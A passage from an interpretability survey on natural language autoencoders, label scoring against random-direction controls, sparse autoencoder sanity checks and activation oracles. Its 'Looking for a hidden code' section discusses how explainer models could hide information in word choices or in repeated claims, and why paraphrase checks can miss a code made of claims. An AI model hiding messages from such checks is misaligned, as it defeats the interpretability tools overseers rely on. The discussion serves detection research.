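In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model turns an activation into text and another turns the text back into an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three Claude models and reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6 to 0.8 with descriptions of under 500 tokens. This is consistent with the table, which covers random directions, because real activations are spread very unevenly through the space.

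Cover and Thomas work out the best way to allocate a limited number of bits when some axes vary more than others. Their method is to set an acceptable error per axis, give each axis whose variance exceeds it enough bits to bring the error down to that level, and give the other axes none. In the toy space with variances of 16, 1 and 1, two bits are enough to cut the error on the first axis from 16 to 1. The total error is then 3 out of 18, so describing the first axis alone recovers 83% of the variance. If the three variances were equal, two bits could recover at most 60%.

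The effect is much larger in a large space. Suppose, with invented proportions, that 200 of the 3,584 axes shared 80% of the variance equally and the rest shared the remaining 20%. Then 450 bits could recover 76% of the variance, compared with 16% for isotropic random directions. This calculation assumes a Gaussian distribution, which needs more bits than any other with the same spread, so real activations may be easier still to specify. They probably form clusters and curves, and a codebook can concentrate on the regions they occupy. An NLA's reconstructor is adapted from a language model, so its weights already hold most of the information needed to rebuild the activation, and the text only has to select it. For example, a few words about Korean court history can recover much of what such a model typically computes on a passage about that subject.

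The same calculation predicts that a description written only for reconstruction should omit properties that account for little variance, even if they matter a great deal to the model's behavior. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report results consistent with this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested the descriptions throughout training. The descriptions initially got better at indicating when a book was written and at naming a plausible method behind the model's answer to a math problem, but then got worse at both while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information useful to auditors may have given way to information more useful for reconstruction. They have not confirmed that explanation, but some such competition is unavoidable when descriptions have a fixed length.

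### Looking for a hidden code

Researchers can use this limit to detect an explainer that communicates by code. Suppose an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B reconstructed isotropic random directions to an FVE of 0.7 from 500-token descriptions. Each token would have to carry at least 6.2 bits about the vector on average, about twice the figure assumed for prose. The text would have to be much less predictable than normal writing, and since random directions have no subject matter to describe, the extra bits would almost certainly be a code. Researchers can check the assumption about prose by measuring the average number of bits per token an ordinary language model needs to predict the descriptions, because that average is an upper limit on the information each token carries on average.

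This test works only with isotropic directions. With the invented variances above, 450 bits could also recover covariance-matched random vectors up to 76%, so a high score on them would not by itself be evidence of a code. The test also works only on average, because a particular random direction might lie near something easy to name.

For real activations, the limit is too loose to rule out a hidden code. A few hundred bits may be enough for a good reconstruction, and fluent prose can hide many of them in choices that do not affect its meaning, such as whether to write "big" or "large". NLA training does not discourage this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. They prevented this by first training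 both models on summaries written by Claude. Šekrst and Geld stress that readability comes from this warm start and from a penalty on drifting too far from the style it taught, not from the reconstruction objective.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in the trained NLAs by rewriting the descriptions in several ways and measuring how much worse the reconstructions became. If the information were in the exact wording, a rewrite that kept the meaning would destroy it.

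- Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing, and translating into French each caused only a small drop in FVE, and the drop did not grow as training continued.
- Rewriting for coherence and condensing into a short paragraph caused substantial drops, which may have grown late in training.

The second result is ambiguous because those rewrites also removed content. The coherence rewrite deleted contradictory claims, and the summary kept only two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude there is little evidence of a hidden code, though they think one would probably develop under enough optimization pressure.

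An explanation has four or five short passages, and the order of five passages can carry at most log₂(120), or about 7 bits, so shuffling them could miss nearly all of a code. Paraphrasing and translation are much stronger tests because they change almost every word. These checks are good evidence against a code in the wording, but they can't rule out one made of claims, because the rewrites keep the claims. For example, if the two models had come to use a mention of a certain king to stand for some unrelated property of the activation, the French version would mention the same king and the reconstructor could still use it.

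Quotation is another way to reconstruct an activation without interpreting it. A description that repeated the source text word for word would let the reconstructor recompute the activation, and Bazzani and Mossing list this among the degenerate solutions of the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some quoting, but their source texts were too long for a description to quote in full. Quotation can't help with a random direction, because it has no source text.

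### Describing without specifying

A short description of a random direction can still be true. For example, "texts in French tend to have positive projections on this direction" might be true of a random direction and leave nearly everything else about it unspecified, just as "a tall man" can accurately describe someone without identifying him.

Suppose that French has its own axis, and a sentence tells the reader which side of that axis a direction lies on. Cover and Thomas calculate that one such bit leaves about 36% of the variance of a single Gaussian number, so the sentence recovers about 64% of the variance along that axis. That is 0.018% of the variance of a random direction in 3,584 dimensions. If the reader believed a false sentence, the reconstruction would be worse by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A reconstruction score for the whole vector therefore barely depends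 on whether the sentence is true. To check the sentence, one would have to measure the projections of French texts onto the direction.

A true description may also give very little information. For example, a description that places a direction on the positive side of the French axis fits about half of all random directions. A description is more informative when it excludes more of the alternatives, and a reader can test this by checking whether it fits other random directions equally well.

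The limit matters less for the meaningful directions that a dictionary missed, because we wouldn't expect them to be spread evenly over the space. Paulo and Belrose's feature for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations takes about ten words to describe. A reader who knew enough about how a language model represents such citations might be able to rebuild the direction closely from those words. By the same counting, fewer than one in 2^2,600 of all directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions can be rebuilt to 70% from 450 bits. All the directions that a model uses could still be among them, but counting alone can't show whether they are.

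## Why do random directions look meaningful when judged by the texts that activate them?

Most descriptions of directions come from *example-based explainers*, which use the texts with high projections on a direction, not the vector itself. The top texts for random directions often have something in common too. Much of this is chance, because a random direction overlaps slightly with every feature, and its top texts tend to contain a strong feature that happens to overlap with it more than most features do. A label can therefore fit all the top texts but fail for most other texts with fairly high projections.

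### How an example-based explainer works

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a typical pipeline for describing SAE features. They ran a language model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. They then showed a second model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, and asked it for a short description. In an example from the research group EleutherAI, the marked phrases include "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", so a sensible label would be "idioms".

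To score a label, the researchers give it to another model along with new excerpts. There are three common scores:

- In *simulation*, the model predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations.
- In *detection*, the model decides whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt.
- In *fuzzing*, the excerpts have some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

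Paulo and colleagues found that these scores correlated with people's ratings of the same labels at 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The scores therefore agree fairly well with human judgment, but they only measure whether a label predicts which texts activate a feature, not what steering with the feature does.

Researchers can run the same pipeline on any direction by using the projection onto it in place of the feature's activation, so random directions can serve as a control.

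### The first controls

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used random directions as a control in image models. At the time, researchers often interpreted a neuron by looking at the images that activated it most. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions in a network that reads handwritten digits. The top images for one direction shared a loop at the lower left, and those for another shared a rounded stroke at the top. The researchers found similar results with AlexNet, an image classifier, and concluded that single neurons were no easier to interpret than random directions. They judged this by eye, without scoring it.

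*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) did score it and reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers used images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and colors. For each neuron, they took the 0.5% of image locations where it was most active and compared them with the outlined area for each concept. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the area shared by the two was more than 4% of the area they covered together. They then randomly rotated the 256 axes of one AlexNet layer, so that each new axis was a random direction. The rotated layer contained the same information, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

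These results are compatible because the two groups looked at different parts of the ranking. Szegedy and colleagues looked at a handful of images from the top, while Bau and colleagues used many more locations and penalized a direction for missing instances of the concept. A direction whose top ten images all show dogs looks coherent in the first test, but it fails the second if it misses nearly all the other dogs.

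The best-known control on a language model is in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). They ranked about 625,000 sentences from four datasets by their projections on single axes and on random directions in BERT's final layer. Annotators then looked for a shared property in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences came from the top of a ranking or were chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single axes, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the randomly chosen sets. The patterns were therefore mostly real properties of the top sentences, although some annotators found patterns much more often than others.

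The patterns depended heavily on the dataset. The Quora questions that most strongly activated axis 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with dates, and the top sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who used only the Quora questions would have given the axis a clear but misleading label. On average, an axis had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

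The closeness of 80% and 82% is not very surprising, because Bolukbasi and colleagues compared two fairly arbitrary sets of directions. The axes of BERT's final layer are more like the axes of the residual stream, whereas those of the AlexNet layer are special in the same way as an MLP's neurons. To find out whether random directions look as coherent as directions we have reason to think are meaningful, we have to compare them with directions from a learned dictionary.

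### How chance alignment produces a pattern

The cosine similarity between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, or 0.017 for Qwen2.5-7B, where d = 3,584. But a model may have very many features, and some will overlap with a given random direction much more than that.

Suppose there are 262,144 features, and treat their directions as random too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a standard bound, according to which the chance that a given feature has a cosine similarity of at least t with a random direction is no more than exp(−d t²/2). The expected number of features above t is then at most

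262,144 × exp(−3,584 t²/2),

which falls to 1 at t = √(2 × ln 262,144 / 3,584) ≈ 0.083. The bound is slightly too generous, and a more exact calculation puts the best match at about 0.077. This feature is nearly five times as well aligned as a typical one, though the overlap is still small.

Such small overlaps can still determine which passages rank highest. Suppose a million passages each have 50 active features, all with strength 1. Each passage's projection on the random direction r is a sum of 50 small overlaps, some positive and some negative. The projections have a standard deviation of √(50/3,584), or 0.12, and the highest of the million is about 0.6.

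Now suppose that 200 of the passages are recipes, that a recipe feature has a strength of 20 on each of them, and that this feature has a cosine similarity of 0.06 with r. (About 40 of the 262,144 features would be at least that well aligned.) The recipe feature adds 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 to the projection of every recipe, so the recipes take the top 200 places. An explainer shown the top 20 passages would label r "recipes", which would be correct for all 20. But a passage needs a projection of only about 0.28 to be in the top 1%, and 9,800 of the 10,000 passages above that level are not about cooking.

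The example works only because one feature is much stronger than the others. If the 40 best-aligned features were all equally strong and common, the top 20 passages would cover many subjects, and an explainer would find no pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues similarly note that the top ten sentences for a direction combining ten concepts might include one for each concept.

In BERT, some sentences rank near the top in many directions at once. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest filled 48% of the top-ten places across BERT's 768 axes. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 axes. The patterns persisted after they removed these outliers, so there must be another cause. They also found that similar sentences cluster in BERT's activation space. If one sentence in a cluster has a very high projection onto a direction, its neighbors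 usually do too, so the top ten will share a subject even if no direction represents that subject.

This also explains why a random direction's apparent meaning changes with the dataset. If a collection contains no recipes, the recipe feature has no effect on the ranking, and some other combination of strength and overlap determines the top passages.

### Why polysemantic directions have the same problem

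A label based on top examples can also fail for directions that a model uses. Suppose a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature for sailing and 0.5 with one for tax law. If the sailing feature reaches a strength of 10 and the tax feature only 6, they contribute up to 6 and 3 to the direction's activation. All the top passages will be about sailing, and the label will leave out tax law.

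In these examples, an explainer can tell a random direction from a polysemantic one only by looking below the top passages. In the polysemantic case, it would find a second clear subject there, because a contribution of 3 is far above the background of about 0.12. In the random case, it would find a mixture of everything. A sample of 40 passages from the top 1% would include about one recipe, and only a very vague label would accurately describe the whole sample.

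Paulo and colleagues tested how the choice of examples affects the labels written for SAE features. Labels written from the most active examples were specific and good for ruling out inactive texts, but they became less accurate as the activation got weaker. Labels written from examples across the whole activation range were more accurate at low activations, but were sometimes too broad to be informative.

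One can also measure a feature's coherence without writing a label. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) asked people to pick out the one excerpt of five that did not activate an SAE feature. The other four all came from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. People were right 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the highest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower for the weakest activations, but still well above chance. Typical SAE features therefore become less coherent at weaker activations, but not as mixed as we would expect the random direction above to be. This makes the lower part of the range better than the top for comparing SAE features with random directions.

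### The choice of scoring texts changes the verdict

The label "recipes" can be nearly perfect or nearly useless for r, depending on which passages one uses to score it.

| Passages used for scoring | Correlation between the label's predictions and the projections |
|---|---|
| 5 recipes and 5 random passages | 0.98 |
| Recipes only | None, because the label predicts the same value for all of them |
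| All 1 million passages | 0.14 |

Detection scores vary in the same way. If the scorer had to separate recipes from random passages, the label would be almost perfect. If it had to separate the top 1% of passages from the rest, the label would identify only 2% of the top passages and be 51% accurate on a balanced set.

Early work on automated explanation often used a mixture of the most active passages and random ones. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in 2023, using GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL. Neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text may barely activate a given neuron. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported *top-and-random* scores, which use this mixture.

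"Language models can explain neurons in language models" used the same score to search for directions that are easy to explain. Starting from a random direction, the researchers had GPT-4 write a description, adjusted the direction to raise the description's score, and repeated the two steps. The resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons in the same layer. Some directions outside the neuron basis therefore have accurate short labels, but this result doesn't measure how well random directions score, since the optimized ones are no longer random. A high score is also weak evidence that the model uses these directions, because the procedure selected them for that score.

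Top-and-random scores can also reverse a comparison. In 2023, researchers used them to compare directions found by sparse coding, an early form of SAE, with the neuron basis, random directions, principal components and independent components in the small model Pythia 70M. In an MLP layer, the learned directions scored highest. In the residual stream, they scored no higher than the neuron basis. But when the researchers scored the top and random passages separately, the learned directions beat every alternative on both.

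The reason was that some axes of the residual stream had high values throughout a passage, for instance one consisting mostly of numbers. A label such as "numeric values" could separate these passages from random ones without predicting which tokens had the highest values. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives a formula that separates the two effects:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

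Here r is the simulation score, r_w is the correlation within passages, and r_b is the correlation between the passages' averages. η² is the share of the true activations' variance that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predicted activations. Suppose 81% of a direction's variance lies between passages, so η = 0.9. If a label correctly predicts each passage's average but nothing about individual tokens, then r_b = 1 and η̂ = 1, and its score is 0.9.

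For 400 of the neurons that Bills and colleagues had labeled, Chen calculated that knowing only each passage's average activation would be enough to score 0.288. GPT-4's predictions for individual tokens scored 0.160. Reports of a top-and-random score should therefore include the within-passage correlation.

Fuzzing has a similar weakness. On Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features, most stored excerpts are centered on the most active token. Chen found that answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without reading the label, scored 0.979. Language models that read the label averaged 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct some of the marks, and the rule's score falls to 0.880 if those marks were placed at random. There was also no clear sign that the language models used the position of the marks. Still, a high score on such data is informative only if a wrong label scores much lower.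 In a simulation test on excerpts that were not centered this way, one scorer reached 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They labeled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. Labels for the random copies scored lower in the smaller models, but in the largest model the trained and random scores largely overlapped.

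As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so a word no longer had a consistent encoding. The scores fell to near chance. The scorer was therefore probably not just relying on the kind of cues Chen describes, since those would have raised the control's scores too.

The labels for the random networks were probably accurate, because a random network preserves a lot of information about its input. Suppose a token's encoding has the form D z, like an SAE's reconstruction, where D contains directions and z contains their strengths. Multiplying this by a random matrix W gives (W D) z, which has new directions but the same strengths. An SAE can find the new directions as it would have found the old ones. Heap and colleagues could not determine whether random networks mainly preserve this structure or also add to it.

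In the random networks, each feature tended to be active on one or a few specific tokens, while features in later layers of the trained networks were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. A label such as "the word 'return'" can have an excellent score even in a random network. The score correctly measures how well the label predicts the feature's activation, but it doesn't show whether training produced the feature.

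In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and scored labels by detection, using 50 excerpts that activated the feature at various strengths and 50 that did not. A fully trained SAE scored 0.90, while one whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored 0.88.

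That second result is weaker evidence than it looks that random directions are as interpretable as learned ones, though it has often been used that way. Which texts activate a feature depends only on the encoder, which was free to learn. The decoder directions could also move away from their random starting points, as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with them. Such a direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point. Chance alone would give at most about 0.08 in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and not much more in Gemma's 2,304. Leask and colleagues treated a similarity of 0.4 as a match for Gemma SAEs, so the constrained decoder could have learned many features well enough to meet that threshold.

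The SAE with a random, fixed encoder is the fairest comparison for a random direction, because it ranks texts by their projections on random directions and learns only how high a projection must be to count as an activation. Korznikov and colleagues report that about 30% of its features had a detection score above 0.7. So a substantial minority of random directions get labels that predict their activations reasonably well.

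Even this test may make random directions look more meaningful than they are. The SAE allowed 160 of its 73,728 features to be active on each token, so the average feature was active on about 0.2% of tokens. The excerpts in the test therefore came from near the top of the ranking, where chance alignment has the largest effect. A lower threshold would probably have reduced the scores, as it does for the recipe label.

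### One label for many features

Labels can also look good because they are too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of labeling a feature "the word 'stop'" when it is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Only texts that use "stop" in other ways would expose the mistake.

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how often different features have exactly the same label. Experts had written 235 different labels for 722 SAE features from two models, and 82.1% of the features shared their label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features.

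Identifying one feature out of 722 takes log₂(722), or about 9.5, bits of information. McCann calculates that a label supplied 6.65 bits on average, which leaves the equivalent of about seven equally likely candidates. Detection scores do not measure this ambiguity, because if "plural nouns" predicts the activations of all 101 features equally well, it gets a high score for each.

These figures may overstate the problem for SAEs in general. Many of the labels concerned singular and plural forms, so the collection included an unusual number of closely related features. The labels also averaged only three words. Many of the shared labels covered features in different layers, which may represent the same property at different stages of the computation. In that case the label could be right about all of them, and a reader who also knew the layer would have fewer candidates.

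To detect vague labels, McCann proposes testing each one against similar features. The scorer would see pairs of texts, one that activates only the target feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and use the label to decide which text belongs to the target. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. McCann did not run this test, which would need roughly 32 times as many calls to the scoring model as a single detection score.

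The same test would be useful for random directions. A few axes account for much of the variance in the residual stream, so the same few properties may determine which texts most strongly activate many random directions. A label such as "text with many numbers" could then be true of a large share of those directions.

### Where trained dictionaries do better

The controls do not show that trained SAEs are no better than random directions. Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that conclusion, and they found more abstract features in the trained networks. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of the scores.

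Training did make a clear difference in several of their other measurements. One is *sparse probing*, which tests whether a simple classifier can recognize a property of a text, such as its language or sentiment, from the activations of one or a few features. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives their results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder near its random start | Random encoder |
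|---|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing accuracy, one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Probing accuracy, five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues call the randomized SAEs competitive, which fairly describes the single-feature results. But with five features, the classifier using the random encoder was wrong 27% of the time, compared with 15% for the trained SAE. Across two models and several layers, the trained SAEs had significantly higher FVE in all 30 comparisons and significantly better single-feature probing in 21. The randomized SAEs came closer to matching the trained ones in tests that edit the model's activations, which involve more than the texts that activate a feature.

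The difference between the label scores, 0.90 and 0.88, comes from a single training run and is too small to support a strong conclusion. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that automated label scores also don't reliably distinguish SAE designs. Scores near the top of the scale leave little room for differences, particularly when the inactive examples are random texts.

Trained dictionaries have an advantage on harder tests, such as predicting activations within a passage or recognizing a property from a few features. The advantage mostly disappears when the test is to separate strongly active texts from random ones. One would therefore expect to find a convincing label for the texts that most activate an off-dictionary direction whether or not the direction means anything. A stronger case that it does would need a label that holds across the direction's whole range and on several datasets,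 and that predicts its projections better than equally careful labels for covariance-matched random directions predict theirs.

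## How does a language model describe a vector that it is given directly?

A vector-reading explainer receives the vector itself, so it does not depend on a choice of example texts. As in steering, researchers use the vector to change the activation at a token position before the remaining layers run. The rest of the prompt is a question about what appears at that position, and the model continues the prompt as if it had read something there.

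All the explainers below work this way, but they differ in which vectors they were trained on and in their training objective, which determines what counts as a good answer.

### Patching without training

The first versions, from 2024, used the model as it was. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe four steps:

1. Run a model on a source prompt and store the activation at one layer and token position.
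2. If necessary, transform this vector, for instance because a different model will describe it.
3. Run the describing model, up to a chosen layer, on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X".
4. Replace the activation at the placeholder with the stored vector, run the remaining layers and let the model write its answer.

When they did this for the last token of "Alexander the Great", early layers produced descriptions of Great Britain, later ones of the Great Depression, and still later ones of Alexander. Of twelve tasks that involved reading a fact or attribute from a vector, the method did significantly better than trained linear classifiers on six and about as well on five.

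The vector is the only thing the second prompt contains from the source prompt, so any information about the source must have come through it. But the remaining layers can add information that the vector doesn't contain. If a vector identifies France, the answer may mention Paris even if nothing in the vector represents Paris. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the rest of the computation can decode the information from the vector, which is weaker than saying that the vector stores it.

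Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used almost the same procedure on Llama 2 70B and proposed a way to detect some of these additions. They compute a relevancy score for each word of a description:

score = P(word | prompt, earlier words, vector) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

In their example, an activation yields "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The vector might raise the probability of "Mount" from 0.001 to 0.4, which gives it a score of about 0.4. "Attraction" would score close to zero because the words before it already make it likely. "Everest" might get a low score after "Mount" for the same reason, so a low score doesn't show that a word is unrelated to the vector. A high score shows that the vector caused the word, but not that the word describes the vector accurately.

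Both methods insert real activations. *Self-explaining SAE features*, also from 2024, applied the idea to SAE directions, which have no natural length. The researchers asked Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X" and replaced the activation at "X" with the direction multiplied by a number. The answer depended heavily on that number. The model's explanations were contradictory when it was too small and generic when it was too large, as in "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific".

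The researchers tried 32 strengths for each feature and ranked the results by the uncertainty about the first word of the answer and by the similarity between the SAE direction and an activation later in the network. The similarity indicates whether the signal reached that point. A judge model rated the explanations as agreeing with the Neuronpedia labels for slightly over half of the features. The researchers then read 100 of the disagreements. Under lenient grading, only the new explanation was right in 33 cases and only the old label in 9. Under strict grading, the numbers were 20 and 21.

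One feature was active on words beginning with "char". The model's explanations for it included "a give or gift", probably because of "charity". A reader who didn't already know the pattern could hardly have worked it out from that explanation. Choosing the strength is also harder for an unlisted direction, because there is no label to compare the results with.

Untrained patching is unreliable partly because the model has never processed such input. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced a token's encoding with an activation from a late layer, an untrained copy of the model produced nonsense. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a small amount of fine-tuning clearly improves descriptions of SAE features. It also reports that a model learns to explain its own features better than a different, more capable model does. This is a reason to build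 an explainer from a copy of the model it explains.

### Training on questions with known answers

An *activation oracle* (AO) is a copy of a model that researchers have fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. In the version by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, a prompt might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with one question mark for each activation supplied. After the second layer, the activation h at each placeholder changes to

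h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where v is the vector to describe and ‖v‖ is its length. Dividing by ‖v‖ gives the vector a length of 1, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes it as long as the activation already there. This is called *norm matching*. In the toy space, suppose the placeholder's activation is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0.2, 0.1, 0.2), which has length 0.3. The result is (3, 0, 4) + 5 × (0.67, 0.33, 0.67) = (6.33, 1.67, 7.33). A vector ten times as long in the same direction would give exactly the same result.

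Earlier work had replaced the activation at the placeholder with the vector. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that, training made the placeholder's own activation grow by a factor of up to 100,000 before it reached the injection layer, so they switched to adding the vector to the activation.

They trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

- In about 600,000 examples, the AO has to predict the tokens just before or after the activations it receives.
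- In about 336,000, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true or a review is positive.
- In about 64,000, it answers questions about a model's instructions, for example what tone a hidden instruction told the model to use.

In every case the researchers had the text that produced the activations, so they could derive the right answer from it. Using all three kinds of data gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. On models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without stating it, the AO named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other method that used the model's internals. The word did not appear in the prompt, so the AO must have done more than repeat the text.

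Karvonen and colleagues also wanted AOs to accept SAE features and differences between activations. They used their AO on differences without training it on any. They did try training it on SAE features, using about 180,000 yes-or-no questions based on 45,000 labels. The AO became much better at describing features but improved little on the main tests, so they left this data out of the final version.

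*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the published AOs often give answers too vague to be wrong, and that they invent details when a question calls for specifics. Many apparent successes may also come from *text inversion*, in which an AO reconstructs the nearby text from the activation and answers from that text.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute some of this to the training data in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). They argue that the answers to many of the older questions about instructions are hard to recover from the activations, so training on them may reward guessing. To replace these questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The answer had to be hard to infer from the text of the first part but plausibly present in its activations.

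On their benchmark, where guessing scores 0, this change alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Three other changes had smaller effects: taking the text for the token-prediction task from the model's own output, supplying activations from five neighboring layers, and doubling the injection strength. All four changes together raised the score to 0.435. Doubling the strength made little difference overall, but a score for avoiding false claims rose from 79% to 85%. Bauer and colleagues still call the gains in capability marginal and say the new AOs often hallucinate.

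### Training on labeled SAE features

SAEVerbalizer, by Meng and colleagues, learns from SAE directions paired with labels. The prompt ends with "The target concept is:", and the model completes it in at most 15 tokens. Meng and colleagues add the direction v at the last four positions of the formatted prompt:

h′ = h + α n v / ‖v‖

Here n is the average length of the activations at those positions, and α is 0.2, so the injected vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation there. The exact strength matters much less than in untrained patching. Agreement with the reference labels was nearly the same for every α from 0.1 to 1, as long as training and testing used the same value. Only the layers after the injection are trained, so the space where the SAE's directions are defined doesn't change.

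The labels come from Neuronpedia, where models wrote them from the texts that most activate each feature. Meng and colleagues checked 200 random features from one SAE by hand. For 155 of them (77.5%), the top texts had no coherent pattern, and the label was accurate for only 23 of the other 45. So they used a judge model to keep only features with a consistent pattern and a specific label that matched it, and trained on up to 48,000 of these.

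Another judge scored each new description by comparing it with the Neuronpedia label. The table shows the share of descriptions that agreed with their labels for the best version, which reads layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B. None of the test features were in the training data.

| Test features | Number | Untrained model | 1,500 training pairs | 48,000 training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that met the training standard | 1,000 | 1.6% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
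| Labels that met a stricter standard, early SAE entries | 200 | 2.5% | 74.0% | 80.5% |
| Labels that met the stricter standard, whole SAE | 1,000 | 1.2% | 41.3% | 56.1% |

The model cannot have memorized these labels, so it has learned to extract some information from the directions. Most of the improvement came from the first 1,500 pairs, which suggests the fine-tuning mainly gave the model access to information it already contained. Results were much worse in smaller models and later layers. Agreement was between 4% and 11% for a 1-billion-parameter model with an SAE near its last layer.

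The comparison with the untrained model may exaggerate the effect of training. The untrained model's agreement of 1–3% is far below the roughly 50% in *Self-explaining SAE features*. That project used a different model, SAE and judge, discarded features with a weak signal, and tried 32 strengths for each of the rest. An untrained model with a carefully chosen strength might therefore do much better than the one in the table.

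Agreement with the reference label also doesn't show that a description is correct, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. The reference labels are based on top texts, so a description could repeat a label's mistakes and still score well. The judge was lenient, too. It was instructed to accept a description that was broader or narrower than the reference, or strongly associated with it, and to answer no only if the two were meaningfully unrelated. By that standard, "animals" would match "spaniels". Comparing each description with a different feature's label would show how often the judge accepts a match by chance.

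The test features had also passed the same kind of filter as the training features, so the scores apply to features that have both a coherent pattern and an accurate label. If the 200 features checked by hand are typical, only about 11.5% of an SAE's features meet both conditions, and most of the rest have no clear pattern in their top texts.

Some descriptions may be better than the reference labels, though. Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer describes it as "forever". In the texts that activate the feature most strongly, the most active token is always "forever".

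A model can describe vectors from a different model. Meng and colleagues trained a matrix to convert activations of the 1-billion-parameter model into those of the 27-billion-parameter model. With it, the larger model described the smaller model's features slightly better than the smaller model's own verbalizer did. The larger model's greater ability may have outweighed the advantage of a model reading its own activations.

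### Training on reconstruction

The other trained explainers need a known answer for every vector. An NLA avoids this requirement for most of its training by using the activation itself as the target. Both of its models are versions of the model whose activations it describes:

- The *verbalizer* writes the text. Its prompt asks for four or five short passages describing a vector. One special token marks where the vector goes, and the activation, scaled to a fixed length, replaces that token's encoding.
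- The *reconstructor* has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned matrix and offset convert its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale all activations to length 1. If z is the description of an activation h and R(z) is the reconstruction, the loss is the average squared error:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

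In the same notation, with m for the mean activation,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

For example, if guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the NLA's is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Training begins with the warm start on Claude's summaries. The researchers cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* retrains an NLA with deliberately implausible summaries to investigate whether these guesses can cause false claims.

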